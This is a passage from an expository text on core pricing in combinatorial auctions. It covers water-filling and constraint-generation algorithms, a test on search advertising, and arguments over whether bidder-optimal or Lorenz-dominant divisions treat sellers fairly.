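Given a program that finds the best allocation, however, the auctioneer can check all the constraints at once with a single run. Researchers call the program's task winner determination, so we can call each run a winner-determination call. To test payoffs π, the auctioneer lowers every bid of each bidder i by πᵢ, though never below zero, and asks for the allocation with the highest total. For a group S, the best total after the reductions is at least w(S) minus the payoffs of its members. If the members of S are the winners after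 the reductions, their total is at most that amount. The highest total is therefore

$$\max_{S}\Big[\, w(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \Big].$$

The core constraints all hold if and only if no coalition could offer the seller more than the current revenue while its members keep their current payoffs. If any could, the coalition that could offer the most has the most violated constraint.

In the five-bidder example, payoffs of (45, 50) leave the seller 65. The reduced bids are 15 for A from bidder 1 and 50 for B from bidder 2, and the losing bidders' bids stay the same. The highest total is 70, from bidder 4's 20 for A and bidder 2's 50 for B. This exceeds the seller's revenue by 5, the same amount by which bidder 1's payoff exceeds its cap of 40.

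The program must be able to handle reduced bids, which can be harder to handle than the original ones. For example, a bidder that values each item separately can submit one number per item. After a reduction of 10, its bid for any package is the sum of the numbers for the items in that package minus 10, which no list of item values can express. Hartline and colleagues note that reduced bids are no harder to handle in advertising auctions.

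### Raising one bidder at a time

These calls are already enough to compute a bidder-optimal outcome exactly. The auctioneer raises the winners' payoffs one after another, as in the earlier proof that such an outcome exists. A bidder's payoff can rise by at most the seller's current revenue minus the highest total of the reduced bids without that bidder. Finding this amount takes one call.

In the example, the best total without bidder 1 is 120, so its payoff rises to 160 − 120 = 40. Bidder 1's bid for A is now 20 and the seller's revenue is 120. Without bidder 2, the best total is bidder 3's 60, so bidder 2's payoff rises to 120 − 60 = 60. The resulting payoffs, (40, 60), are exactly bidder-optimal. The method needs one call per winner plus one for the efficient allocation, the same number as VCG.

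The drawback is that the order decides who gains, and an auctioneer would have to defend it to the bidders.

### Raising all payoffs together

Hartline and colleagues avoid this problem by raising all payoffs at the same rate, as if filling connected tanks with water. They call the method water-filling. It works as follows:

1. The auctioneer sets all payoffs to zero, finds the efficient allocation, and treats its winners as active.
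2. The auctioneer raises the payoffs of all active bidders by the same amount, as far as the core allows. A binary search finds this amount by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The search ends with two nearby points, one inside the core and one just outside, whose total payoffs differ by at most ε. The auctioneer keeps the inside point.
3. The auctioneer reduces the bids by the payoffs at the outside point and finds the winners. Any active bidder that is not among them becomes inactive, and its payoff stays where it is.
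4. If any bidders are still active, the auctioneer returns to step 2.

In the five-bidder example, bidders 1 and 2 are active at the start. With ε set to 1, the search covers raises from 0 to 100. It first tries 50 for each winner, which leaves the seller 60. The reduced bids of bidders 2 and 4 total 70, so this point is outside the core. A raise of 25 leaves the seller 110, and no allocation of the reduced bids totals more, so this point is inside. The next trial, 37.5, is also inside, and the one after it, 43.75, is outside. After eight trials the limit lies between 39.84 and 40.23.

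| Round | Active bidders | Point kept | Point just outside | Winners at the outside point | Bidder that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (39.84, 39.84) | (40.23, 40.23) | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (39.84, 60.16) | (39.84, 60.94) | 3 | 2 |

Without rounding, the path goes from (0, 0) to (40, 40), where bidder 4's offer for A stops bidder 1. Bidder 2 then continues alone to (40, 60), where bidder 3's offer for the pair stops it. The run with ε = 1 takes 18 calls, including the one that finds the efficient allocation. With ε = 0.01 it would take 32, because each halving of the error adds one call to each search.

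The auctioneer needs the outside point to find out who must stop. At (39.84, 39.84), bidders 1 and 2 still have the highest total, 80.31 against 80.16 for bidders 2 and 4, so looking for the winners there would give the auctioneer no reason to stop bidder 1.

#### Why it works

The proof uses the coalitions that win at the outside points. Each one's constraint is violated at its outside point. The inside point has a total payoff at most ε lower, so the same constraint has at most ε of slack there, which makes the coalition ε-tight. It stays ε-tight for the rest of the run because payoffs never fall and the kept point stays in the core.

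An active bidder belongs to every coalition found so far, since a bidder stops once a coalition that excludes it is found. Raising active bidders' payoffs therefore cannot violate those coalitions' constraints, which limit only the payoffs of bidders outside them. The next violated constraint must come from a new coalition that excludes at least one active bidder, so each round stops at least one. When no active bidders remain, every bidder is missing from some ε-tight coalition, so by the test the outcome is ε-bidder-optimal.

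With n bidders there are at most n rounds. If we measure all bids as fractions of the highest one, each round needs about log₂(n/ε) calls for its search and one more to find who stops. The algorithm therefore needs O(n log(n/ε)) calls, plus O(n² log(n/ε)) steps for the other arithmetic. With ten winners and an ε of one thousandth of the highest bid, the auctioneer needs at most 151 calls, compared with eleven for VCG prices.

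If finding the best allocation takes too long, the auctioneer can limit the search to a smaller set of allocations, such as those with at most four advertisements. The algorithm then works as before, but the core it uses covers only deals within that set.

#### Other directions

The auctioneer can raise the payoffs equally or unequally, as long as it raises only active bidders' payoffs. Raising them equally gives the worst-off winner as much as the core allows, to within the error, which is an idea behind the leximin rule.

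Hartline and colleagues also describe a variant called VCG-pursuit, which moves in a straight line from the current point towards the VCG payoffs. In the example, it goes from (0, 0) towards (40, 80) and reaches the slanted edge at (33.33, 66.67). Each winner gets five sixths of its VCG payoff, and the prices are 26.67 for A and 33.33 for B. In general the winners receive only roughly equal fractions, because some winners' payoffs may have to stop rising before others do.

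Neither version minimizes the seller's revenue in general. In the earlier auction with three winners, where both losing bidders needed item A, raising all payoffs equally gives payoffs of (5, 5, 5) and revenue of 15, but the lowest core revenue is 10. The VCG payoffs are all equal, so VCG-pursuit ends at the same point. Hartline and colleagues list as an open problem whether a similarly fast method could optimize an overall objective.

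### Does the ascending proxy auction end at a bidder-optimal outcome?

The ascending proxy auction, in which proxies bid in rounds on the bidders' behalf, also computes core prices. Researchers disagree about its outcome when bidders report truthfully. Day and Raghavan write that it produces a bidder-optimal core outcome from any collection of bids, and Hartline and colleagues describe it the same way. In a draft of *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) made the stronger claim that it reaches the core outcome with the lowest revenue. In the abstract of the published article (2002), they claim only that the outcome is in the core for the reported values.

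Only the weaker claim holds in general. In *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with four spectrum licences, a 10 MHz and a 20 MHz licence in each of two regions, East and West.

| Bidder | Package | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both 10 MHz licences | 10 |
| 2 | both 20 MHz licences | 20 |
| 3 | both 20 MHz licences | 25 |
| 4 | both East licences | 10 |
| 5 | both West licences | 10 |

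Bidders 1 and 3 should win, for a total value of 35. The VCG prices are 0 for bidder 1 and 20 for bidder 3. These prices are in the core, because bidders 4 and 5 together offer only 20, so they give the only bidder-optimal outcome. But Ausubel and Milgrom point out that bidder 1 will probably pay a positive price if everyone is truthful.

At first, bidders 4 and 5 compete against bidder 1 together with bidder 2 or 3. Whenever bidders 4 and 5 are ahead, the proxies of bidders 1, 2 and 3 all raise their bids. If the bid steps are small, bidder 1 has bid about 7.5, and bidders 2 and 3 about 12.5 each, by the time bidders 4 and 5 reach their limits of 10. Bidders 2 and 3 then bid against each other until bidder 2 stops at 20. Bidder 3's bid alone now matches those of bidders 4 and 5, but bids never come down, so bidder 1 still pays about 7.5. The seller receives 27.5 instead of 20, and bidder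 1 could pay 7.5 less without making any other bidder worse off. Bidder 1 can avoid the extra payment by reporting values that leave it a profit of almost 10.

Truthful reports lead to the bidder-optimal outcome when the coalition values are submodular, meaning that a bidder never adds more value to a group after others join it. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, in this case, a bidder whose current bid would give it less than its VCG payoff is always among the provisional winners, so its proxy does not bid further. In the licence example, bidder 1 adds nothing to bidders 4 and 5 but adds 10 once bidder 3 joins them, so the coalition values are not submodular, even though the VCG outcome is in the core.

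The proxy auction can also end at a bidder-optimal outcome without submodularity. In the five-bidder example, the bids of bidders 1 and 2 rise together until they total 60, which is bidder 3's limit. The prices are about 30 each, and the payoffs are about (30, 70).

The auction can be slow because every round needs a winner-determination call. Bidder 3's proxy has to bid up to 60, so with bid steps of 1 the auction takes at least 60 rounds. Halving the step doubles this minimum, but it adds only one call to each search in water-filling.

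### Core constraint generation

Day and Raghavan developed the method that spectrum regulators adopted, core constraint generation. It relies on the fact that only a few of the core constraints usually matter. Bünz, Seuken and Lubin, in *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe its steps:

1. The auctioneer starts from the VCG prices.
2. With one winner-determination call, the auctioneer finds the coalition that could offer the seller the most at the current prices.
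3. If this offer is no higher than what the winners pay, the prices are in the core and the method ends.
4. Otherwise, the auctioneer adds that coalition's core constraint to a list. A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, finds the prices with the lowest total that satisfy every constraint on the list. No price may be below the VCG price or above the bid. The auctioneer then returns to step 2.

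In the five-bidder example, the VCG prices total 40 and bidder 3 offers 60. Adding its constraint raises the total to 60, and the next call finds no better offer.

A longer example from Bünz and colleagues has seven bidders. Bidders 1 to 4 each bid 10 for a single item, A, B, C and D respectively, and win. Bidder 5 bids 12 for all five items, A to E. Bidder 6 bids 8 for A, B and E, and bidder 7 bids 8 for C, D and E. The VCG prices are all zero. When several price lists have the same lowest total, the auctioneer takes the one closest to the VCG prices.

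| Prices of A, B, C and D | Winners pay | Highest offer | Coalition that makes it | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 5 | all four prices total at least 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 14 | 1, 2 and 7 | C and D cost at least 8 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 12 | 16 | 3, 4 and 6 | A and B cost at least 8 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 | several | none |

Only three of the 128 constraints were needed, and the last two imply the first. Water-filling reaches the same prices here because all four payoffs can rise together to 6.

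The method always ends at a minimum-revenue core outcome, but Hartline and colleagues object that nobody has proved a good bound on the number of rounds. Each round requires solving an NP-hard problem. Day and Raghavan report short running times with up to 128 items and 500 bids. Bünz and colleagues generated auctions of six types, with 128 or 256 items and 1,000 to 4,000 bids. Average times for the standard method ranged from about 8 minutes to almost three hours, not counting the time to compute VCG prices. Auctioneers often limit the number of bids each bidder may submit to finish the computation in time, so a faster method could let bidders express more of their values.

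Bünz and colleagues try to make more progress in each round. Suppose three winners bid 10 each for A, B and C, and a losing bidder offers 6 for A and B. The standard method may require all three prices to total at least 6, which leads to prices of 2 each. But the losing bidder doesn't want C, so the prices of A and B alone must total at least 6. With this stronger constraint, the next prices are 3, 3 and 0, which are final. They remove irrelevant winners, like the winner of C, from constraints, split a constraint into several when it covers separate conflicts, and add constraints for the second-best coalitions that the software finds along the way. These changes cut the average running time to between 24% and 61% of the standard method's.

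General optimization methods can also find a minimum-revenue core outcome within a guaranteed number of calls. Hartline and colleagues tested one of these, Vaidya's cutting-plane method, and found it impractical because its running time grew roughly in proportion to 1/ε and was long even at a coarse ε of 0.1.

### A test on search advertising

Hartline and colleagues tested water-filling on data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advertiser there can offer the same advertisement in sizes from three to fourteen lines of text, for example by adding links. Space on the page is limited, so several short advertisements may together displace a long one, just as bidders 1 and 2 displace bidder 3.

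The 2018 version of the study uses 19,996 auctions drawn at random from all those Bing ran on January 23, 2018. On average, seven advertisers offered a total of 107 advertisements, and the page could show at most four, one per advertiser. The study treats an advertiser's value for a place as its bid per click times Bing's estimate of the probability of a click. For each auction, it finds the best allocation and then calculates three sets of prices: core prices from water-filling, VCG prices, and generalized second prices. Under generalized second pricing, the industry standard, each advertisement's price depends on the value of the next one in the ranking.

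The table gives average revenue as a multiple of VCG revenue with ten lines, and average running time in milliseconds.

| Lines available | VCG revenue | Second-price revenue | Core revenue | Core gain over second price | VCG time | Second-price time | Core time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.96 | 57% | 2.36 | 0.72 | 12.57 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 2.37 | 54% | 6.71 | 1.64 | 35.22 |
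| 20 | 1.14 | 1.72 | 2.32 | 35% | 10.24 | 2.53 | 54.46 |
| 25 | 1.16 | 1.86 | 2.42 | 30% | 13.01 | 3.18 | 68.16 |
| 30 | 1.17 | 1.97 | 2.50 | 27% | 14.14 | 3.72 | 78.20 |
| 35 | 1.18 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 20% | 16.65 | 3.97 | 86.56 |

Core pricing took about five times as long as VCG, which the paper describes as acceptable for Bing. The abstract of this version reports that core pricing raises revenue by almost 100% over VCG and almost 20% over generalized second pricing. The 20% figure matches the table only for the largest space. With ten lines, the gain over generalized second pricing is nearly three times as large.

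The gains are much smaller in the journal version, published in *Operations Research* in 2022. There, Hartline and colleagues report that core prices raise almost 26% more revenue than VCG but slightly less than generalized second pricing. On these figures, a search engine that uses generalized second pricing would not raise its revenue by switching to core prices, at least before advertisers adjust their bids.

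The journal version also reports that water-filling raises about 9% more revenue than other core pricing rules. Those rules all minimize the seller's revenue over the core, whereas water-filling may stop at a bidder-optimal outcome with higher revenue, as in the auction with three winners. The extra 9% therefore comes out of the advertisers' payoffs, and the core constraints do not require it.

All these figures treat the bids as the advertisers' true values. Bing collected the bids while it ran a version of generalized second pricing with minimum prices, which the simulations leave out. Advertisers had reason to bid below their values in that auction, and many use software that learns how much to bid. Some also have budgets, or aim for sales instead of clicks. The paper therefore interprets the results as the short-run effect of a change in prices, before advertisers respond.

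They also suggest how bidding might settle afterwards. Advertisers could bid truthfully once, then lower their bids by the payoffs they receive. In the five-bidder example, the winners would get payoffs of 40 and 60 and would next bid 20 and 40. These bids are an equilibrium, which bidders 1 and 2 reach without knowing anyone else's values. The authors say that this kind of process provably settles when each bidder wants only one package but fails to settle in some other package auctions. They conjecture that it does settle in search advertising.

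Finally, the study compares how evenly the prices treat the winning advertisers, using the ratio of the largest payoff among them to the smallest. Core pricing tended to fall between VCG and generalized second pricing on this measure. Raising payoffs equally does not guarantee equal payoffs, because a core constraint can stop one advertiser's increase early and leave its price far above its VCG price. The ratio also doesn't measure the winners' total payoff, so it would stay the same if every winner's payoff fell to a tenth and the seller kept the difference.

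## Is the bidder-optimal division fair between seller and buyers?

The definition of a bidder-optimal outcome compares only the bidders' payoffs. The argument that this treats the seller fairly has four steps.

1. The auction gives the goods to the bidders who value them most, so prices only divide a fixed sum, w(N), between the two sides.
2. If the winners pay less than some rival group offered, the seller and that group have a fair complaint.
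3. Once the winners match the rival offers, the seller has no claim to more.
4. Prices above that level give bidders a reason to bid below their values.

If all four steps hold, the auctioneer should cut prices until a rival offer blocks every further cut, which leads to a bidder-optimal outcome.

### The case for stopping at the rival offers

Day and Raghavan stress this argument most for sales by public agencies. In their view, winners who pay less than their rivals offered have not shown that they are the right recipients, which matters most when the seller has a duty to allocate fairly. They also hold that only competition, not the pricing formula, should raise payments. A second-price auction of a single item works this way.

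They expect such a rule to reassure the public, because the auctioneer cannot then pick prices in its own interest. As an example of public demand, they cite the Air Transportation Association, which represented the airlines when the US government was considering auctions of airport landing slots. It wanted auctions that were not "designed to maximize payments from airlines". But the airlines would have been the buyers, so their preference for low prices is weak evidence about what the seller is owed. For sales between private firms, Day and Raghavan argue that a seller that takes as little as it can may keep its trading partners and attract more bidders next time.

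New Zealand's experience suggests that core prices do not always reassure the public. Day and Milgrom mention that people lost their jobs there after the government sold spectrum in second-price auctions, in which the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second-highest. They use the episode to show how hard it is to defend rejecting a higher offer. But for each licence taken alone, the second-highest bid is the bidder-optimal core price, and the government had not rejected a higher offer from any losing bidder.

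### When rival offers are low

Maniyar gives an example with no rival offers. A seller has three identical licences, and two buyers want one each, which they value at 10 and 8. In the only bidder-optimal outcome, both buyers get their licences for free, so the payoffs are (0, 10, 8), with the seller's listed first. The core also contains (6, 6, 6), with prices of 4 and 2, and (18, 0, 0), in which both buyers pay their full values.

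*Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) looks for truthful auctions whose revenue is competitive with a benchmark, the lowest core revenue. In the licence example this benchmark is zero, so an auction that gives the licences away meets it.

A defender of the bidder-optimal outcome can answer that zero is the competitive price here. If each licence had a different owner, one owner would be left without a buyer and would undercut the other two, so every core price would be zero. On this view, a government that owns all three licences should not charge more just because it has no competitors.

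However, the buyers' payoffs also depend on their positions. A buyer's VCG payoff is its marginal contribution. By the same measure, the seller contributes everything, since nobody can create any value without the goods. In the example, the seller contributes 18 and the buyers contribute 10 and 8, which add up to twice the sum available. The bidder-optimal division gives both buyers their full contributions and gives the seller nothing. If a party's claim rests on its contribution, the third step of the argument needs a separate reason for putting the buyers first.

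#### The frequency assignments in DeKalb and Kenosha

The American incentive auction of 2016–17 produced a real case of this kind around DeKalb and Kenosha. T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for three frequency blocks and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for three others, but both paid nothing. Dish Network received the seventh block, for which it had bid nothing. Maniyar reports two other areas with zero revenue in the same auction.

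The VCG prices were zero because either carrier's bid alone was enough to keep Dish from winning the block it wanted. A core outcome would have raised about $237,000, less than 2% of the two carriers' bids.

The case is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because the carriers had already bought a number of interchangeable blocks in each area during the main stage. Their $12.2 million in the later assignment stage measures only what they would have paid extra for particular frequencies. According to *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017), the assignment stage raised gross proceeds nationwide from about $19.63 billion to $19.77 billion, an increase of about $136 million, or less than 1% of the total.

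The Federal Communications Commission chose VCG prices for this stage to keep bidders from moving money into it from the main stage, because the auction could end only after main-stage bids had reached a minimum average price in the largest markets. Ausubel and colleagues, who helped design the auction, think this concern justified the choice, but that a core-selecting rule is probably better when the regulator does not care which stage the money comes from. Prasad and colleagues note that a core-selecting rule would also have caused practical difficulties in other stages.

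#### Who takes part in the bargaining

Day and Raghavan describe a bargaining game that leaves the seller out. An auctioneer announces VCG prices, and the losing bidders protest because the outcome is outside the core. The auctioneer then tells the winners to agree among themselves on core prices, or it will cancel the sale. Nash's bargaining theory predicts that they will choose the core outcome that maximizes the product of their payoffs.

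In Day and Raghavan's three-winner example, the lowest core revenue is 38, and the winners would agree on prices of about 15.7, 12.3 and 10.3, for a total of 38.3. What the seller gets depends only on the core constraints and the winners' bargaining with one another, even though the threat to cancel is the seller's.

In the licence example, the winners would agree to pay nothing. If the seller also bargained, and everybody still got nothing without an agreement, the same theory would predict the division with the highest product of all three payoffs, which is (6, 6, 6). The seller's revenue thus depends on whether the rules include the seller in the bargaining.

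### A division that counts the seller

Maniyar's *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, published in November 2026, treats the seller as one of the parties and looks for the most equal division in the core. It compares divisions by Lorenz dominance. One division Lorenz-dominates another with the same total if, for every k, its k worst-off parties together get at least as much as the k worst-off in the other. For example, (40, 40, 20) Lorenz-dominates (50, 30, 20), because the worst-off party gets 20 in both, but the two worst-off together get 60 in the first and 50 in the second.

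Maniyar uses Lorenz dominance as the standard because it does not depend on any one measure of fairness. By a theorem that goes back to Hardy in 1929, a Lorenz-dominant division is at least as good as every other under any welfare function that adds up the same increasing function of each party's payoff, as long as extra money never counts for more when a party already has more. This covers the product of payoffs in Nash's theory and the rule of helping the worst-off party first.

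This generality leaves many divisions incomparable. For example, (7, 1, 2) gives the worst-off party more than (5, 5, 0) does, but (5, 5, 0) gives the two worst-off parties more in total. A set of divisions may therefore have no Lorenz-dominant member.

Maniyar proves that the core has exactly one when buyers are substitutes, the condition under which the VCG outcome is in the core. Write mᵢ for buyer i's VCG payoff. The seller gets an amount σ, and each buyer gets σ or its VCG payoff, whichever is smaller. The payoffs must add up to the whole value, which determines σ:

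$$\sigma + \sum_{i} \min\{\sigma, m_i\} = w(N)$$

The left side strictly increases with σ, so there is only one solution. In the licence example the equation is σ + min{σ, 10} + min{σ, 8} = 18, which gives σ = 6 and the division (6, 6, 6).

The auctioneer can also reach this division by starting from the VCG payoffs and moving money from the buyer with the highest payoff to the seller. If that buyer drops to the next-highest buyer's payoff, the auctioneer then takes equally from both. The transfers stop when the seller's payoff equals the highest payoff among the buyers.

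Another of Maniyar's examples has two goods. Buyer 1 values the first at 60, and buyers 2 and 3 value the second at 40 and 30. The VCG payoffs are 30 for the seller and 60, 10 and 0 for the buyers. Buyer 1 pays nothing because no one else wants the first good. Moving 15 from buyer 1 to the seller leaves each with 45 and doesn't change the other payoffs. Buyer 2 still pays 30 because its payoff is already lower than the seller's.

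#### Why it is the most equal core division

When buyers are substitutes, the VCG outcome is in the core. Moving money from a buyer to the seller never breaks a core constraint, so the division with σ is then in the core too.

This division dominates every other core division. A party that gets more in another core division must get more than σ there, because a buyer who gets less than σ in this division already gets its VCG payoff, the most it can get in any core outcome. A party that gets less in the other division must get less than σ there. We can therefore turn the other division into this one by moving money only from parties above σ to parties below it, without anyone crossing σ. Each such transfer makes the division more equal.

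In this division, the seller gets at least as much as any buyer, and therefore at least an equal share of w(N). If a buyer got more than the seller, the auctioneer could move money from that buyer to the seller and stay in the core, so the division would not be the most equal one. The seller can get more than the buyers because moving money from the seller to a buyer may break a core constraint.

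#### When it agrees with the bidder-optimal outcome

When buyers are substitutes, the VCG outcome is the only bidder-optimal one. Maniyar shows that it is also Lorenz-dominant exactly when the seller's VCG payoff is at least as high as every buyer's.

When one item is sold and the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8 under both the bidder-optimal and Lorenz-dominant rules, so the seller gets 8 and the winner gets 2. If the second-highest bid is 3, the bidder-optimal price is 3, but the Lorenz-dominant price is 5, which splits the value equally. In general, the Lorenz-dominant price for one item is the second-highest bid or half the highest bid, whichever is larger. Under this rule, a winner in New Zealand whose bid was more than twice the next one would have paid half its own bid.

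The two rules can also give the same division when buyers are not substitutes. An auctioneer can solve the equation for σ in any auction, because it uses only the total value and the VCG payoffs. If the resulting division satisfies all the core constraints, it is Lorenz-dominant in the core, because the proof of dominance relies only on the fact that no core outcome gives a buyer more than its VCG payoff.

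In the five-bidder example, the total value is 160 and the VCG payoffs of the two winners are 40 and 80. The solution is σ = 60, since 60 + 40 + 60 = 160. The winners' payoffs add up to 100, the most the constraint for bidder 3 allows. The most equal core division therefore gives 60 to the seller, 40 to bidder 1 and 60 to bidder 2. This is the bidder-optimal outcome at one end of the slanted edge.

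The Lorenz-dominant division is bidder-optimal whenever it gives the seller more than it gives any buyer. If it were not bidder-optimal, the auctioneer could move a little money from the seller to some buyer and stay in the core. That buyer gets less than the seller, so the transfer would make the division more equal. This is impossible because the Lorenz-dominant division is already the most equal one in the core.

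The two rules therefore conflict only when the strongest buyers would otherwise end up ahead of the seller. If rival offers are high, even someone who wants an equal division has no reason to raise prices above those offers.

DeKalb and Kenosha had low rival offers, and the two carriers' VCG payoffs were their whole bids, $3.5 million and $8.7 million. These payoffs are outside the core, so the buyers are not substitutes and Maniyar's theorem does not apply to the paper's opening case. The equation still works there, giving the government and U.S. Cellular $4.35 million each and T-Mobile $3.5 million. U.S. Cellular would pay half its bid and T-Mobile would still pay nothing. The total payment is far above the $237,000 the core requires, so this division is in the core and is the most equal one.

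In other auctions, the division given by the equation is outside the core. In the earlier sale of two spectrum licences, for example, one bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and two others each offer $2 billion for one licence. The equation gives the seller and the two winners $1.33 billion each. This division is unstable because the seller and the losing bidder could create $2 billion on their own, more than the $1.33 billion they receive together. The Lorenz-dominant core division gives the seller $2 billion and each winner $1 billion, and it is again bidder-optimal.

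Finally, a Lorenz-dominant division may not exist. Maniyar constructs an auction with three goods, three buyers and a total value of 12. Its core contains (4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 4.5) and (5, 2, 1, 4), with the seller's share listed first. The second division gives the worst-off party 1 instead of 0.5, but the first gives the three worst-off parties a total of 7.5 instead of 7. No core division is at least as equal as both, so the auctioneer would still have to choose between measures of fairness.

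### Could an auction charge these prices?

No efficient, truthful auction can reach the Lorenz-dominant division in general. An efficient, truthful auction with core outcomes must charge VCG prices, so it reaches the Lorenz-dominant division only if that division is the VCG outcome for every combination of values the buyers might have. This is impossible if each buyer might place no value on the goods. When only one buyer wants them, VCG gives that buyer the whole value and the seller nothing, which is not the Lorenz-dominant division.

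The auctioneer could instead apply the equation to whatever the buyers report. Suppose that in the licence example buyer 2 truthfully reports 8, while buyer 1 reports 4 instead of 10.

| Buyer 1's report | Buyer 2's report | σ | Buyer 1 pays | Buyer 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Buyer 1 saves 4 by understating its value and cannot lose its licence, since there are enough for both buyers. Buyer 2 can then do the same by reporting 2, and each buyer keeps lowering its bid in response to the other. This auction still selects core outcomes from the reported values, so by Day and Milgrom's theorem it has an equilibrium in truncations with the bidder-optimal payoffs. In that equilibrium both buyers bid zero and the seller gets nothing, as under VCG.

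In Day and Milgrom's equilibrium, the buyers know each other's values, but private values do not help the seller either. *Impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (2016) shows that any efficient auction that selects core outcomes in equilibrium gives the seller and the buyers the same profits as VCG.

These results show that the seller may not be able to collect a larger share by writing a pricing formula that is more generous to the seller. This supports the fourth step of the argument, but it does not show that the seller deserves less.

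Sellers can also set a reserve price before the bidding. With a reserve price of 4 on each licence, neither buyer can lower its price by misreporting, and the payoffs are (8, 6, 4). But if buyer 2's value were 3, a useful licence would stay unsold, so reserve prices sometimes reduce efficiency. Opening prices served as reserve prices in the incentive auction. Ausubel and colleagues advise regulators who want more revenue to raise the opening prices of individual products rather than set a minimum on the total.

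### A bargaining game that reaches the equal division

Maniyar replaces the auction with a bargaining game between parties who know all the values. The goods always go to the buyers who value them most, and the parties bargain only about prices.

1. The seller proposes a payoff for itself and one for each buyer, which together use up the whole sum.
2. The buyers accept or refuse in a fixed order. If all of them accept, the game ends.
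3. The first buyer to refuse keeps its goods and settles at once, at an exit payoff that the rules determine.
4. The seller then makes a new proposal to the remaining buyers about the remaining sum.

The exit payoff is the larger of two amounts. The first is the amount the seller proposed for itself, capped at the buyer's VCG payoff. The second is what would remain if the seller took its proposed amount and every other remaining buyer got that same amount, capped at that buyer's own VCG payoff.

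Suppose the total is 100, buyer 1's VCG payoff is 60 and buyer 2's is 20. The Lorenz-dominant division gives 40 to the seller, 40 to buyer 1 and 20 to buyer 2. The table shows what happens if buyer 1 refuses and the game continues in equilibrium.

| Seller's proposal for itself | Same amount, up to 60 | What would remain | Buyer 1 leaves with | Seller ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
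| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Both amounts are necessary. If buyer 1 could claim only as much as the seller, the seller could ask for 30, let buyer 1 leave with 30, and get 50 of the remaining 70. If buyer 1 could claim only what would remain, the seller could ask for 60, let buyer 1 leave with 20, and get 60 of the remaining 80.

Maniyar proves that, when buyers are substitutes, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game gives the Lorenz-dominant payoffs. In such an equilibrium, every party's plan is best for it from each point in the game onwards. Whatever the seller proposes, a buyer that refuses leaves with at least its Lorenz-dominant payoff, so the seller cannot get more than σ. The seller can secure σ by asking for exactly σ, because a buyer that refuses then leaves with its own share and the others' shares do not change.

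The rules of Maniyar's game never mention the final division, let the seller propose any division, and never waste any of the value. Maniyar imposes these conditions to exclude games that simply punish every other proposal. But the exit payoff already builds in equal treatment, since a buyer may claim as much as the seller does. Maniyar defends this with Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, in which two equally patient parties split the gain almost equally. A different exit payoff would lead to a different division, so the game carries out the equal division but gives little independent reason to think it fair.

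The game also requires whoever enforces the rules to know each buyer's VCG payoff. A public seller with that knowledge could simply charge the prices it considers fair.

### Other points between the extremes

Game theorists have proposed several compromises between the best outcome for the buyers and the best for the seller. One of them, Thompson's fair division point, was designed for the assignment game, in which every buyer wants one item. It lies halfway between the two extremes of the core. In the house example, where core prices ran from 1 to 10 for one house and from 0 to 7 for the other, it gives prices of 5.5 and 3.5.

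A coalition's slack is the amount its members together get beyond what they could create alone. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest slack as large as possible, then the next-smallest, and so on. The Shapley value gives each party the value it adds when it joins those already present, averaged over all orders in which the parties could arrive.

The table gives the payoffs of the seller, buyer 1 and buyer 2 in three sales.

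| Division | Three licences, values 10 and 8 | One item, values 10 and 8 | One item, values 10 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder-optimal | (0, 10, 8) | (8, 2, 0) | (3, 7, 0) |
| Lorenz-dominant | (6, 6, 6) | (8, 2, 0) | (5, 5, 0) |
| Midpoint | (9, 5, 4) | (9, 1, 0) | (6.5, 3.5, 0) |
| Nucleolus | (9, 5, 4) | (9, 1, 0) | (6.5, 3.5, 0) |
| Shapley value | (9, 5, 4) | (6.33, 2.33, 1.33) | (5.5, 4, 0.5) |

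The Lorenz-dominant division gives the buyers more than the midpoint does in all three sales. The midpoint splits each buyer's VCG payoff equally between that buyer and the seller. In the licence example, the seller gets 5 from one buyer and 4 from the other, for a total of 9. The Lorenz-dominant division counts the seller as one of three parties, so the seller gets only 6 even though it takes part in both trades.

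In the five-bidder example, the nucleolus also gives the seller more than the Lorenz-dominant division does, 100 instead of 60. Under the nucleolus, the winners get 20 and 40, half their VCG payoffs.

Under the Shapley value, an auctioneer may have to pay a buyer that wins nothing. With one item and values of 10 and 8, the losing buyer gets 1.33, because it adds 8 in one of the six orders in which the seller and the two buyers could arrive, and nothing in the other five. It adds 8 when it arrives after the seller and before the other buyer. The seller and the other buyer together get 8.67, but they can create 10 without the losing buyer, so the division is outside the core.

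The compromises also differ in how much they encourage low bids. At the midpoint, every winner with a positive VCG payoff could gain half of that payoff by misreporting, even when rival offers are high. Under the Lorenz-dominant rule, the winner in the sale with values of 10 and 8 can't gain by misreporting, because it already pays the second-highest bid.

An equal division also depends on who counts as one party. If the two licence buyers merge into one firm that values two licences at 18, the Lorenz-dominant division gives the firm and the seller 9 each. Separately, the two buyers get 12 in total, so a single firm would gain 3 by bidding under two names. The midpoint gives the buyers a total of 9 in both cases.

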